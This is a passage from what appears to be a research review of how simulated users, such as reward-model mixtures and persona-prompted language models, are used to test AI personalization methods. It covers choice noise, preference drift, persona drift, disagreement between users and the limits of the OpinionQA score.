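| *PARIKSHA* (reported as over 90%) | 90% | 0.05 | 95% | 8.9 points |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, "much better" | 74% | 0.15 | 85% | 6.9 points |
| The same, all pairs | 68% | 0.20 | 80% | 6.0 points |
| The same, "slightly better" | 59% | 0.29 | 71% | 4.2 points |

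These error rates may be too high because they count every mismatch as a slip. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, point out that people may also answer a repeated question differently because their preferences have really changed or because of a passing mood.

If every test pair has the same probability ε of having its label flipped, and ε is below 0.5, this noise can't reverse the expected order of two methods, but it makes the order harder to detect. At ε = 0.2, researchers need about three times as many test comparisons to establish the same difference, and with a small test set the worse method may come out ahead by luck.

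The ranking of two methods can reverse if users slip more often on close pairs, as they seem to. Suppose half the test pairs are clear and half are close. One method predicts 90% of real preferences on both kinds, and another predicts 98% on clear pairs and 78% on close ones. Their true overall accuracies are 90% and 88%. If users slip on 5% of clear pairs and 40% of close pairs, the observed accuracies are 72% and 74%, so the worse method appears better.

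Noise in the training labels can change which method better predicts what users prefer. Suppose that on each of many topics, 85% of users prefer the popular style of answer. A shared model that always predicts the popular style is right 85% of the time. A separate model for each user, which predicts whatever that user chose last time on the topic, is always right if users are consistent. If one choice in five is a slip, the separate model is right only 80% of the time, while the shared model stays at 85% because the popular style still gets 71% of the recorded choices. With the same rate of slips but three past choices per topic, a separate model that predicts the majority choice is right 90% of the time. An experiment on users with fixed scores would have ranked the separate model first in every case.

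Some methods explicitly assume that users are consistent. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) present UserAlign, which treats each choice as free of error. After every answer, it rules out all descriptions of the user's taste that would have predicted the opposite choice. This narrows the possibilities quickly, but with an error rate of 0.2, the chance that five answers are all correct is only 33%. UserAlign may still work despite mistakes, since it only has to pick a good response from a fixed pool, and the researchers report that it worked with a few questions on both real and simulated users. But testing it only on reward model mixtures would favor the assumption of error-free choices and would not show how much mistakes hurt the results.

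Wu measured how wrong training labels affect shared reward models, but didn't test personalization methods. Reversing a random 30% of labels changed the smaller model's preference on 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps changed it on 40%, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps changed it on 23%. People would do less harm than reversing every close pair does, because someone guessing on those pairs would still get about half of them right. The larger model, with 2 billion parameters instead of 86 million, withstood about twice as many random reversals before its average score gap halved, so size alone doesn't make a method vulnerable to noise. The separate models in the example are vulnerable because each prediction depends on a single choice.

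### Adding Bradley–Terry noise

Experimenters usually make simulated users less consistent by having them choose with the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always taking the higher-scored response. The formula divides the difference in scores by a number T, and a larger T makes users choose the lower-scored response more often. This reproduces much of the inconsistency seen in people. Simulated users sometimes contradict themselves, more often when two responses have close scores, and occasionally prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An experimenter could choose T so that simulated users repeat their choices as often as people do.

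The formula works poorly if the pairs stay the same. With T = 1 and scores that have a standard deviation of 1, about 27% of choices between two random responses go against the user's own scores, but only about 7% of choices between the best and worst responses do. The reward models' unequal scales also cause problems. A user whose main reward model has scores spread ten times as widely as another's will make almost no errors at the same T, so the experimenter needs to standardize the scores or set T separately for each user.

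Bradley–Terry noise also treats errors as random deviations from a fixed preference, but human errors often lean in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators by consistency, the less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistent annotators do err toward lower ratings, collecting more labels won't average the error out.

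Ghafouri and colleagues also describe disagreements that repeat tests would not reveal. One annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The researchers accept that a richer noise model, with separate error rates for each person and item, could fit many of the inconsistencies, but object that it would still not clearly distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

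Whether errors in a user's choices follow a pattern that a method can learn probably matters more for testing personalization. Suppose a user picks the longer response whenever they are too tired to read both. A method that learns this habit will predict the user's recorded choices better, but it may write longer answers than the user wants. Researchers can't easily tell this habit from a taste for detail in real people. They could, however, add the habit to a user simulated with a mixture of reward models, keep the original scores as the user's real preferences, and test which methods mistake the habit for a preference.

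## Do simulated users change over time as people do?

Researchers use the word "drift" for at least four things. A person's tastes may change over months, as when Ana comes to prefer shorter answers. What a person wants may shift within one conversation, as when Ben asks for sympathy first and practical advice ten minutes later. A simulated user prompted with a persona may stop following that persona as a conversation goes on. And a company may update the commercial model behind a simulated user, so that the same persona prompt produces different judgements.

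People's tastes and momentary wants change, and a good simulator would reproduce those changes. Changes caused by a simulator drifting from its persona or by a model update are faults. A reward model mixture with fixed weights shows none of these four kinds of change, because its weights stay the same, it has no persona to drift from, and anyone can keep its reward models unchanged. This makes it a stable way to measure personalization methods, but the results can't show how a method handles a user who has changed.

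### Two years of stated preferences

PRISM-X is the longest follow-up of people's preferences about AI behavior. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants in September 2025, almost two years after the original study. The share of them who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

Participants' stated preferences changed much less. In 2023, each participant had written a short statement of how an AI should behave. When the researchers showed people their old statements, 92.0% agreed that these still represented their preferences. When given the chance, 46.8% edited the text, making 121 single-character changes on average, though some only tidied the wording. The researchers also grouped the preferences in the statements into 20 topics. Only the desire for personalized guidance became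 significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

The 92% figure may overstate how stable people are, because participants saw their old statement before judging it. People in Wu's experiment rarely noticed when their choice had been swapped, and participants shown an old statement may accept it just as readily. The statements are also general, so someone can ask for honest, concise answers in both years and still choose differently between two particular answers, perhaps because their idea of "concise" has changed.

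Stated preferences can also differ from behavior at a single point in time. In PRISM-X, people's explicit judgements of four models matched their behavior, such as which model they wrote to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time. Random picks would match 25% of the time. The follow-up therefore provides good evidence that people still endorse the same broad principles but weak evidence that they would make the same choices. Participants wrote new prompts and judged new models in 2025, so their choices are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

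### Repeated choices

A single repeat of a choice can't separate drift from the ordinary inconsistency that the previous section described. Researchers need repeats at short and long intervals. Suppose people repeat a choice immediately with agreement A, so that only slips cause mismatches. If a person's real preference has reversed by a later date with probability d, the expected agreement on that date is

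A(1 − d) + (1 − A)d = A − d(2A − 1)

If 80% of choices match when repeated immediately and 74% match after a month, then the share of real preferences that have reversed is d = 0.06/0.6, or about 10%. Using the 26% of choices that didn't match after a month would greatly exaggerate the change, because 20% didn't match even when repeated immediately.

In the closest study to this design, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney transplant. They analyzed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more tradeoffs.

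Many of those changes could be slips. Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of drift when they fitted a model to each person's 60 choices in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the two models' predictions agreed, whereas random slips alone would reduce agreement equally at any interval. But some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which may mean they were getting used to the survey rather than changing their moral views. No comparable study seems to exist for choices between AI responses.

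### Changes with the situation

There is even less evidence on how people's wants shift within a conversation. The closest large study, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), compares the same people in different settings. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, it scored three posts from different forums on 26 traits, values and attitudes. About 74% of the variance was between posts by the same person, and 26% was between people.

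The scores describe how people came across in writing, not which answers they would choose, so this result doesn't mean that three-quarters of a person's preferences depend on the situation. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that the within-person share also includes measurement noise, possibly a lot of it. Two methods of scoring the same trait in the same post had an average correlation of only 0.06. Harry and colleagues reply that the methods agreed much better on the overall shape of a post's profile, with an average correlation of 0.71.

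If an experimenter described the user's state in the prompt so that a reward model mixture could respond to it, the simulated user's reaction to feeling anxious, for example, would depend on which reward model had the most weight. When Harry and colleagues gave reward models identical responses with different user profiles, one model gave its highest scores when the user was vulnerable and another gave its lowest.

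The system under test may also change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) reports experiments in which people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in the future. In PRISM-X, users and models also influence each other's tone from turn to turn. A simulated user with fixed mixture weights can't develop a preference for an assistant by using it.

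### Personas that slip

Persona-prompted users change during conversations, but often not in the ways people do. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models play a student with a particular learning style, a mental health patient, and a conversation partner with a life story. A second model played the teacher, therapist or other partner.

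The researchers measured consistency in three ways, using another language model as the judge. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a simulated user's lines that fit the persona description. Line-to-line consistency is the share that do not contradict earlier ones. Question-and-answer consistency measures whether the conversation and the description give the same answers to questions about the persona. The table shows average prompt-to-line consistency, including the results of training a small model to stay in character.

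| Role | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 8B after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 82% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Patient | 66% | 64% | 46% | 90% |
| Conversation partner | 62% | 97% | 99% | 98% |

The larger models stayed in character as students and conversation partners, but not as patients. Abdulhai and colleagues describe simulated patients with depression who are "cured" within a few turns, and suggest that training models to be helpful makes them too cheerful to simulate depression.

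In longer conversations, two of the small models became less consistent with their persona descriptions but more consistent with their own earlier lines. The researchers' explanation is that lines that depart from the persona tend to agree with one another. A simulated user can therefore seem like a coherent person but no longer match its description.

The last column shows results after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each line that the judge considered consistent with the persona. The gains are large, but the same judge supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned what this judge accepts. Human raters also preferred the trained model in a small sample.

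However, the judge's verdicts were sometimes questionable. One persona was an IT technician with impostor syndrome who attributes every success to luck. When the simulated technician spoke of living on borrowed time and fearing that everything would come crashing down, the judge marked the line as out of character, though many people would consider that fear typical of impostor syndrome.

Training a simulator for consistency can also remove changes it should show. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified changes of mind. If a therapist gives good advice, a simulated patient who begins to feel better is reacting as a person might, and a test of the therapist should measure that change. Distinguishing this reaction from a failure to stay in character requires data on how real patients respond to the same advice.

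Other studies confirm that personas drift, but the pattern varies. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the persona prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates civic meetings, measured how accurately turns could be matched to their speakers. Fine-tuning reduced the average change in this accuracy between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080, and the fine-tuned models' later turns were often easier to match than their earlier ones.

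*SPASM* (2026) checks directly whether a simulated user has slipped out of its persona by asking it the same questions about concerns, emotions and motivation before and during a conversation, then measuring how far the answers move in meaning. The check matters most for long conversations, since a persona-prompted user that judges a single pair of responses has little time to slip. If many simulated users drift toward the underlying model's default manner, they become more alike, and a method that correctly learned their personas will lose its advantage over a shared model.

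Updates to the underlying model could have a similar effect between experiments, as Zollo and colleagues warned. The simulated users in PRISM-X, for example, ran on GPT-4o, a commercial model. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how much such updates change simulated users' judgements. Researchers could measure this by having the old version judge a saved set of response pairs twice and the new version judge the same pairs once, then comparing how many choices change between versions with how many change between the old version's two runs.

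### Benchmarks with changing preferences

Several recent benchmarks give their users changing preferences. These users resemble persona-prompted users more than reward model mixtures, because they have profiles and life histories. *DynamicMem* (2026) follows constructed users over 15 months and ties each of 383 changes to a cause. Over a series of tasks, one user in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) gives up spicy food and pork and develops a taste for Cantonese food and durian. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) covers preferences about how an assistant should interact, which vary by context and change at points the designers control. By contrast, *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses long constructed histories in which each preference forms once and then stays fixed.

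Designers or their language models appear to have invented the changes in all of these, with the partial exception of *HorizonBench*. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences that it might affect, and two weeks later they rated the six again. After 17.5% of the 470 events in the analysis, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The benchmark accordingly gives each life event a 15% chance of changing a simulated user's preferences.

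The 17.5% figure depends heavily on how many points a rating must move to count as changed. It would be 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with a threshold of four. The calculation also leaves out people whose planned event didn't happen, so we can't tell from it how many ratings would have changed without the event. The published data include cancelled events, which would allow a rough comparison. The participants rated everyday preferences, such as spicy food, rather than AI responses, and 87% of them worked in data annotation or AI training.

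The human data also determine only how often preferences change and by how much. A language model generates the life event and the user's new preference. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. Three annotators read what the user had said about the event, and the majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases, so most of the generated changes are at least plausible to people.

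Changing preferences may not be the main difficulty in this benchmark. Across 25 models, average accuracy on five-option questions was 25.1% for changed preferences and only slightly higher, 27.9%, for unchanged ones. Every change is also abrupt, so the benchmark can't test how a method tracks gradual changes in taste.

### A user with moving weights

Gradual change is easy to add to a reward model mixture. Suppose the weights of User 1 in the earlier worked example move in equal steps over ten months until they match User 2's. After t months, the weights are

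w(t) = (1 − t/10) × (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) + (t/10) × (0.1, 0.7, 0.2)

The totals for the same three responses then change as follows.

| Month | Brief | Detailed | Chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1.70** | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 | **1.31** | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.18 | **1.31** | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.40 | **1.55** | 1.40 |

The weights change steadily, but the user's choice on this prompt switches abruptly from brief to detailed early in the fourth month. On other prompts, the choice would switch at other times or never. A method that relies on the first three months of choices will keep recommending the brief response long after the user has stopped preferring it.

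This user tests whether a method forgets old data at the right rate. Suppose that each month a method obtains an estimate of the user's weight on reward model 1, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.2, and averages the latest n estimates. Averaging more months reduces the random error but includes more outdated information. If the weight falls by δ a month, the expected squared error is

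0.2²/n + (δ(n − 1)/2)²

In the example, δ is 0.07. The table gives the square root of the expected squared error in month 10.

| Months of data kept | Fixed user (δ = 0) | Slow change (δ = 0.01) | Change as in the example (δ = 0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | **0.14** |
| 10 | **0.06** | **0.08** | 0.32 |

Keeping all the data works best for a fixed user and worst for the changing user in the example, so a benchmark with only fixed users will favor methods that keep all of it. If the simulated users do change, the ranking of methods depends on how fast the experimenter makes them change. Nobody seems to have measured how fast people's choices between AI responses change, so we still wouldn't know which method is better for people. It would be safer to test a range of speeds and report where the ranking reverses.

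The kind of change also matters. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), one experiment introduced three simulated writing preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and the model retained the earlier ones while learning the later ones. This was right because the three preferences were compatible, but retaining an old preference is a mistake when a new one replaces it, as with User 1.

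Weights that change over time, like fixed weights, can't give a simulated user a preference that the original reward models don't capture. This makes it hard to represent the wish for personalized guidance, the only topic that became significantly more common in PRISM-X. PersonalLLM's reward models score a prompt and a response without information about who is asking, so the scores can't reflect whether the advice suits that person.

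## Do simulated users disagree with one another as people do?

Simulated users may disagree more or less often than people do, or equally often but about different things. The amount of disagreement limits how much a personalization method can gain over a single model shared by all users. The pattern of disagreement also matters, because many methods predict one user's choices from those of similar users, which works only if some preferences tend to go together.

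### More varied than one prompted reward model

Zollo and colleagues created 1,000 reward model mixtures and had each choose its favorite of eight responses to every test prompt. A majority chose the same response on only about half the prompts, compared with close to 90% for 500 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of short descriptions of people. At least five of the eight responses were somebody's favorite on roughly 60% of prompts for the mixtures and 30% for the personas, though there were twice as many mixtures and so more chances to include an unusual user. The personas also strongly favored responses from four of the eight language models, while the mixtures spread their choices more widely.

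The experiment simulated these personas with a reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, rather than a conversational model. Developers train reward models to score responses for people in general, so its scores may barely change when it is given a description of a particular person. It is also one of the ten reward models in the mixtures, so the experiment compared all ten with a single one of them given 500 descriptions. The greater disagreement among the ten is therefore unsurprising, and the result is weak evidence about personas simulated with a model such as GPT-4.

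No people judged these responses, so we don't know whether a human majority would form on half the prompts or on many more. But the figure gives a rough idea of how much the reward models' preferences overlap. If ten reward models each picked one of eight responses at random, some response would get at least six of the ten votes on fewer than 1% of prompts. A typical mixture mostly follows one reward model, so a majority on half the prompts means the ten models often favor the same responses.

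For each simulated user, Zollo and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicted from a response's features whether it was that user's favorite or least favorite. Users tended to like responses with educational value and dislike very formal ones, to varying degrees, but had no common preference about length or bullet points. They disagreed more about responses to prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than to prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where". This last result is encouraging, because people would probably do the same.

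### Eight reward models and five annotators

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement the same way for simulated users and people. They call a pair of responses controversial if any user's choice differs from the others', and highly controversial if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority. P-SOUPS, the first dataset in the table, is synthetic, with built-in opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

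| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 synthetic users | 5 people | 8 reward models |
| Controversial pairs | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Highly controversial pairs | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Each user's agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

The reward models disagree on more pairs than the TL;DR annotators do, but usually with only one or two dissenters. More than half of the controversial pairs in TL;DR are highly controversial (27 out of 49), compared with fewer than a fifth in PersonalLLM (16 out of 87). If these figures are representative, people agree more often than reward models do but split more evenly when they disagree.

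Eight reward models and five annotators are too few to establish this. The number of users alone has a large effect on the share of controversial pairs, because every additional user is another chance for somebody to dissent. Suppose each user independently departs from a common answer with probability q. The chance that n users don't all agree is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ

With five users, q = 0.126 gives the 49% disagreement observed on TL;DR. Eight users with the same q would disagree on 66% of pairs, so nearly half of the gap between 49% and 87% could come from having three more users.

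A single reward model can also change the results. User 8, whose sign may be reversed, opposed the majority on 67% of pairs. Since only 16% of pairs were highly controversial, it must have done so alone or with one other user on at least 51% of all pairs. Removing it could make the simulated users appear to agree much more.

The five annotators are also an unusual sample. Dong and colleagues chose the people who had labeled the most pairs, and all five had learned to apply the same criteria to short summaries. Members of the public judging advice about grief or politics would probably disagree more.

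The agreement rates also need a baseline, because each user's own vote counts toward the majority. If five people voted by flipping coins, each would still agree with the majority 69% of the time. In a group of eight, with ties broken at random, the figure would be 64%. The TL;DR annotators' 81% to 87% is therefore less impressive than it looks, although still well above chance.

Some human disagreement comes from mistakes rather than differences in taste. Five people with identical preferences would also disagree on 49% of pairs if each made mistakes on 12.6% of them, an error rate within the range implied by the repeat studies. Independent mistakes at that constant rate would make only 12% of pairs highly controversial, compared with the observed 27%, but mistakes that cluster on close pairs could account for more. All of the disagreement among reward models comes from stable differences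 in their scores, so a simulator tuned to match total human disagreement would overstate the stable differences between people.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. They then compared each user's ranking with the one based on everybody's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with a Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that most people's preferences diverge dramatically from the overall ranking.

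Each user made too few comparisons to support that conclusion. Users wrote 59 different queries on average and the dataset covers 20 models, so with one comparison per query, each model would appear only about six times per user. Bradley–Terry estimates become extreme when a model has won or lost all of its few comparisons, which could distort a user's ranking even if everyone had the same taste. Gârbacea and colleagues attribute the difference between the two correlations to Bradley–Terry's greater sensitivity to individual preferences, but Bradley–Terry is probably also more sensitive to noise.

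### What the OpinionQA score measures

PersonalLLM's one comparison with people uses OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built it to measure how closely a language model's answers match those of the whole population or of 60 demographic groups. The representativeness score is the average over all questions of

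1 − W/(N − 1)

Here N is the number of answer options and W is the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the average number of steps responses would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

Suppose people answer a four-point question as in the first row below.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Score |
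|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Uniform answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Opposite opinions | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Everyone picks the top option | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

The uniform distribution contains no information about the question but scores 0.83, because it is half a step from the human answers when the largest possible distance is three steps.

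PersonalLLM's simulated users scored 0.839 when compared with the American public as a whole. Zollo and colleagues point out that this was higher than the score of any language model in the original study, and that the simulated users also scored highest for 59 of the 60 groups. The exception was people who had not finished high school, for whom an old model called ada scored 0.835 and the simulated users scored 0.832.

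The nine old models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, were easy to beat. The closest competitor for most groups was ada, the smallest of them with 350 million parameters. The much larger text-davinci-003 scored about 0.70 because it usually put over 99% of its probability on one option, as in the last row of the table. Small changes to the prompt also affected scores. On 500 contentious questions, telling the model davinci to read the question carefully and select one option raised its score from 0.79 to 0.84, although this instruction contained no information about public opinion.

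Uniform answers are a more useful comparison. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) measured how far uniform answers were from the answers of 22 demographic groups on those 500 questions. The average distance was 0.178, a score of about 0.82. When they drew new samples from the human respondents, the distance was 0.031, a score of about 0.97. These scores assume that they divided the distances by N − 1, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Their printed formula omits that step, but without it an average of 0.178 would be implausibly small, since even the mildly lopsided question above has a distance of 0.5.

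PersonalLLM's published scores for the same 22 groups average 0.83. Uniform answers score 0.82 and another sample of the same people scores 0.97, so the simulated population scores barely above uniform answers. The comparison is approximate because PersonalLLM's scores may cover the whole question set, not just the 500 contentious questions. The 0.01 difference could easily disappear or grow if both sets of scores used the same questions.

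The scores for individual groups also look like those of a population that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 language models questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the Census Bureau. After averaging over different orders of the answer options, they found that models without instruction training gave nearly uniform answers to every question. All the models appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. In the surveys behind OpinionQA, these groups include people with low incomes and political moderates, while people over 65 and widowed people give the least uniform answers in the categories of age and marital status.

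PersonalLLM's scores follow the same order. Its simulated users match people earning under $30,000 best among income groups and moderates best among ideological groups. They match people over 65 worst among age groups and the widowed worst among marital groups. These differences do not show that the mixtures represent moderates' preferences better than those of widowed people.

A mixture that scores above the uniform level may, however, reflect some real information about people's opinions. A mixture of ten reward models that each chose an answer at random would score slightly below a perfectly uniform distribution, because ten random choices rarely divide evenly. On a two-option question that splits people 70–30, it would score 0.79 on average, compared with 0.80 for uniform answers. It would still be surprising if the mixtures held much information about opinions, because a reward model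 learns to score an assistant's replies, and here it has to score a reply such as "very worried" to a question about the respondent's own feelings.

Language models prompted with a group's description can do better. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, Llama 3 70B had an average distance from the groups' answers of 0.138 with a simple prompt (a score of about 0.86) and 0.094 after training on other survey questions (about 0.91). But such a model gives one set of probabilities for a whole group, such as Southerners, and doesn't simulate individual Southerners with their own opinions.

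### Which opinions go together

Even a perfect OpinionQA score wouldn't show that a simulated population is suitable for testing personalization, because the score treats every question separately. Suppose 100 people each prefer either short or long answers and either a blunt or a gentle tone, and two simulators try to reproduce their preferences.

| | Short and blunt | Short and gentle | Long and blunt | Long and gentle |
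|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Simulator A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Simulator B | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

In all three populations, 50 users prefer short answers and 50 prefer a blunt tone, so both simulators would score 1 on both questions. But a method given only Ana's preference for short answers can predict that she also likes bluntness, and for real people this prediction is right 80% of the time. In simulator A it is right half the time, so learning from other users appears useless. In simulator B, a method would learn that people who like short answers want a gentle tone, which would be wrong for 80% of real people.

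Personalization methods that learn from many users depend on links between preferences. *LoRe*'s basis reward functions and *PAL*'s prototypes, for example, both represent preferences that tend to occur together. In a reward model mixture, these links come from the reward models. If α is very small and each user copies one of ten reward models, then ten two-option questions can produce at most ten of the 1,024 possible sets of answers. Larger values of α allow more combinations, but a user who takes on one reward model's preferences about tone also takes on some of its preferences about everything else.

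No published comparison seems to test whether simulated users combine preferences the way people do. The closest evidence concerns language models without personas. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models fill in a whole census questionnaire, one question at a time, with each model's earlier answers included in the prompt. They then trained a classifier to tell these artificial respondents from real ones. It was right more than 90% of the time for every model, and at least 99% of the time on questions from an American election survey, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

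This confirms that the artificial respondents were unrealistic, but it doesn't show whether the links between their answers were unrealistic, because the models also got the shares for single questions badly wrong. A classifier could use those errors, such as too many people who had given birth in the past year, to identify the artificial respondents.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), persona-prompted language models came much closer to a group's spread of answers when asked to state the whole distribution than when asked for single answers. On the multi-country World Values Survey, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions) was about 0.04 for stated distributions and 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers. But the same models at best tied with simple statistical baselines at predicting individuals. Drawing simulated users' answers from an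 accurate distribution for each question would reproduce the 50–50 splits in the example, but the resulting population would be that of simulator A.

### Why reward models differ

Reward models differ in their preferences because of how developers built them, not because of upbringing, religion or work. In PersonalLLM, three of the ten reward models are built on Mistral, two on Gemma and two on Pythia, and the other three each have a different base model.

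Training data can produce differences that have little to do with taste. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on random subsets of PRISM and of the English part of Community Alignment, 25 times per dataset. Each pair of responses was included in 20 runs and left out of five. They measured how much the models had memorized a pair by comparing how well the models predicted it when it was included and when it wasn't. They then looked for features of the responses and users that explained the results.

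On PRISM, the most important feature was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognize the styles of particular language models and to score some of them higher. People broadly preferred the same language models, but the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs where a person had preferred the usually less popular one. The reward models could not use this feature on Community Alignment because all four responses in a set come from the same language model. There, they memorized something about people with no more than a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

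Two reward models trained on these datasets could therefore disagree because only one had learned to recognize writing styles. PersonalLLM may be especially prone to this, because its eight responses to each prompt come from eight different language models. A simulated user that seems to have a subtle personal taste may just favor the way GPT-4o writes. Some people do like one model's style, but a method that learned only that preference would learn little about what a person wants from a reply.

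Verhoeven and colleagues also found that their reward models used much of their capacity to memorize pairs where people strongly preferred one response. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple cues, such as length and whether the response complied with the request. These cues may decide more of the choices in PersonalLLM, since its responses are all fairly good. The experiments used reward models with 1 billion parameters, plus a check on a larger one. They didn't include PersonalLLM's ten reward models, so how much of the disagreement among those ten comes from such cues is still untested.

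### What people differ about

Zhang and colleagues took the differences they studied in Community Alignment from research on human values. One is between traditional, religious values and secular ones, and the other is between a concern with economic and physical security and a concern with self-expression. These are among the largest differences between the world's populations, and they affect what people want from a chatbot, as with Ana's and Ben's replies about grief. PersonalLLM's reward models were not chosen to differ in either way. Nobody has shown that any of them favors traditional values, or that one that did would also share traditional people's other preferences.

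Simulated users may also disagree less than people do because the responses they choose from are too similar. Zhang and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the responses of 21 leading language models. Zollo and colleagues hoped that using eight models would give them responses that differed in political viewpoint and culture. The survey suggests that adding more models doesn't reliably provide this variety, because the models tend to express similar values. A simulated Ana may therefore have no spiritual reply to choose.

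## How much individual preference can be learned from real annotators?

Every user in a reward model mixture has preferences that a personalization method can learn, because the experimenter sets the user's weights. Real annotators disagree, but their past choices may not reveal how each one differs from the rest. The individual signal is how much a user's own data improves predictions of their choices over a model shared by all users. On the most widely used human datasets, current methods find an individual signal between zero and about one percentage point.

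### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to separate what a population shares from what is particular to each user. A frozen reward model first turns a prompt x and a response y into an embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers. Like LoRe, RBD learns a few basis reward functions, stored as the columns of a matrix V, but it splits each user's weights into two parts:

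rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δᵤ)

User u's weights are the shared weights w̄ plus a personal deviation δᵤ. Suppose there are two basis functions, the shared weights are 1.0 and 0.5, and Ana's deviation is −0.2 and 0.6. Response A scores one point higher than B on the first function and one point lower on the second. Under the shared weights, A's total is higher than B's by 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Ana's weights are 0.8 and 1.1, so she prefers B by 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3.

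Training fits V, w̄ and every δᵤ together, using the Bradley–Terry formula and penalties on large shared or personal parts. The test then sets every δᵤ to zero and predicts choices held out from training. Accuracy should fall if the personal parts contain an individual signal.

Eldagla and colleagues also predicted each user's choices with the weights of another, randomly chosen user. Researchers need both comparisons. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) explains that, in recommender systems, a weight can fit its own user better than someone else's weight does and still be no more useful than a single weight for everybody.

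*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev et al., 2026) shows that the measured benefit of a user's own history can depend heavily on the baseline. Its model used reading histories to sort news articles into categories, a task that does not involve preferences between responses. Using the user's own history beat using a random user's history by 10.1 points, but beat a model trained without any history by only 2.3. The random histories were usually about other topics, which misled the model. Against histories assembled from other people's articles and matched to the user's topics, the user's own history had an advantage of only 0.9 points.

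### Synthetic users and real annotators

The 60 synthetic users of Eldagla and colleagues, which closely resemble reward model mixtures, passed both tests easily. A user's own weights were on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's at predicting that user's choices. In one run, users' own weights predicted 91% of held-out choices, while a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52%.

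On PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own weights predicted their preferences no better than another person's weights did. The Community Alignment experiments used 200 annotators with a median of 225 pairs each, about as many as the synthetic users had. The personal parts of the model changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. Zhang and colleagues had told these annotators to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric, so a shared rubric can't explain the result.

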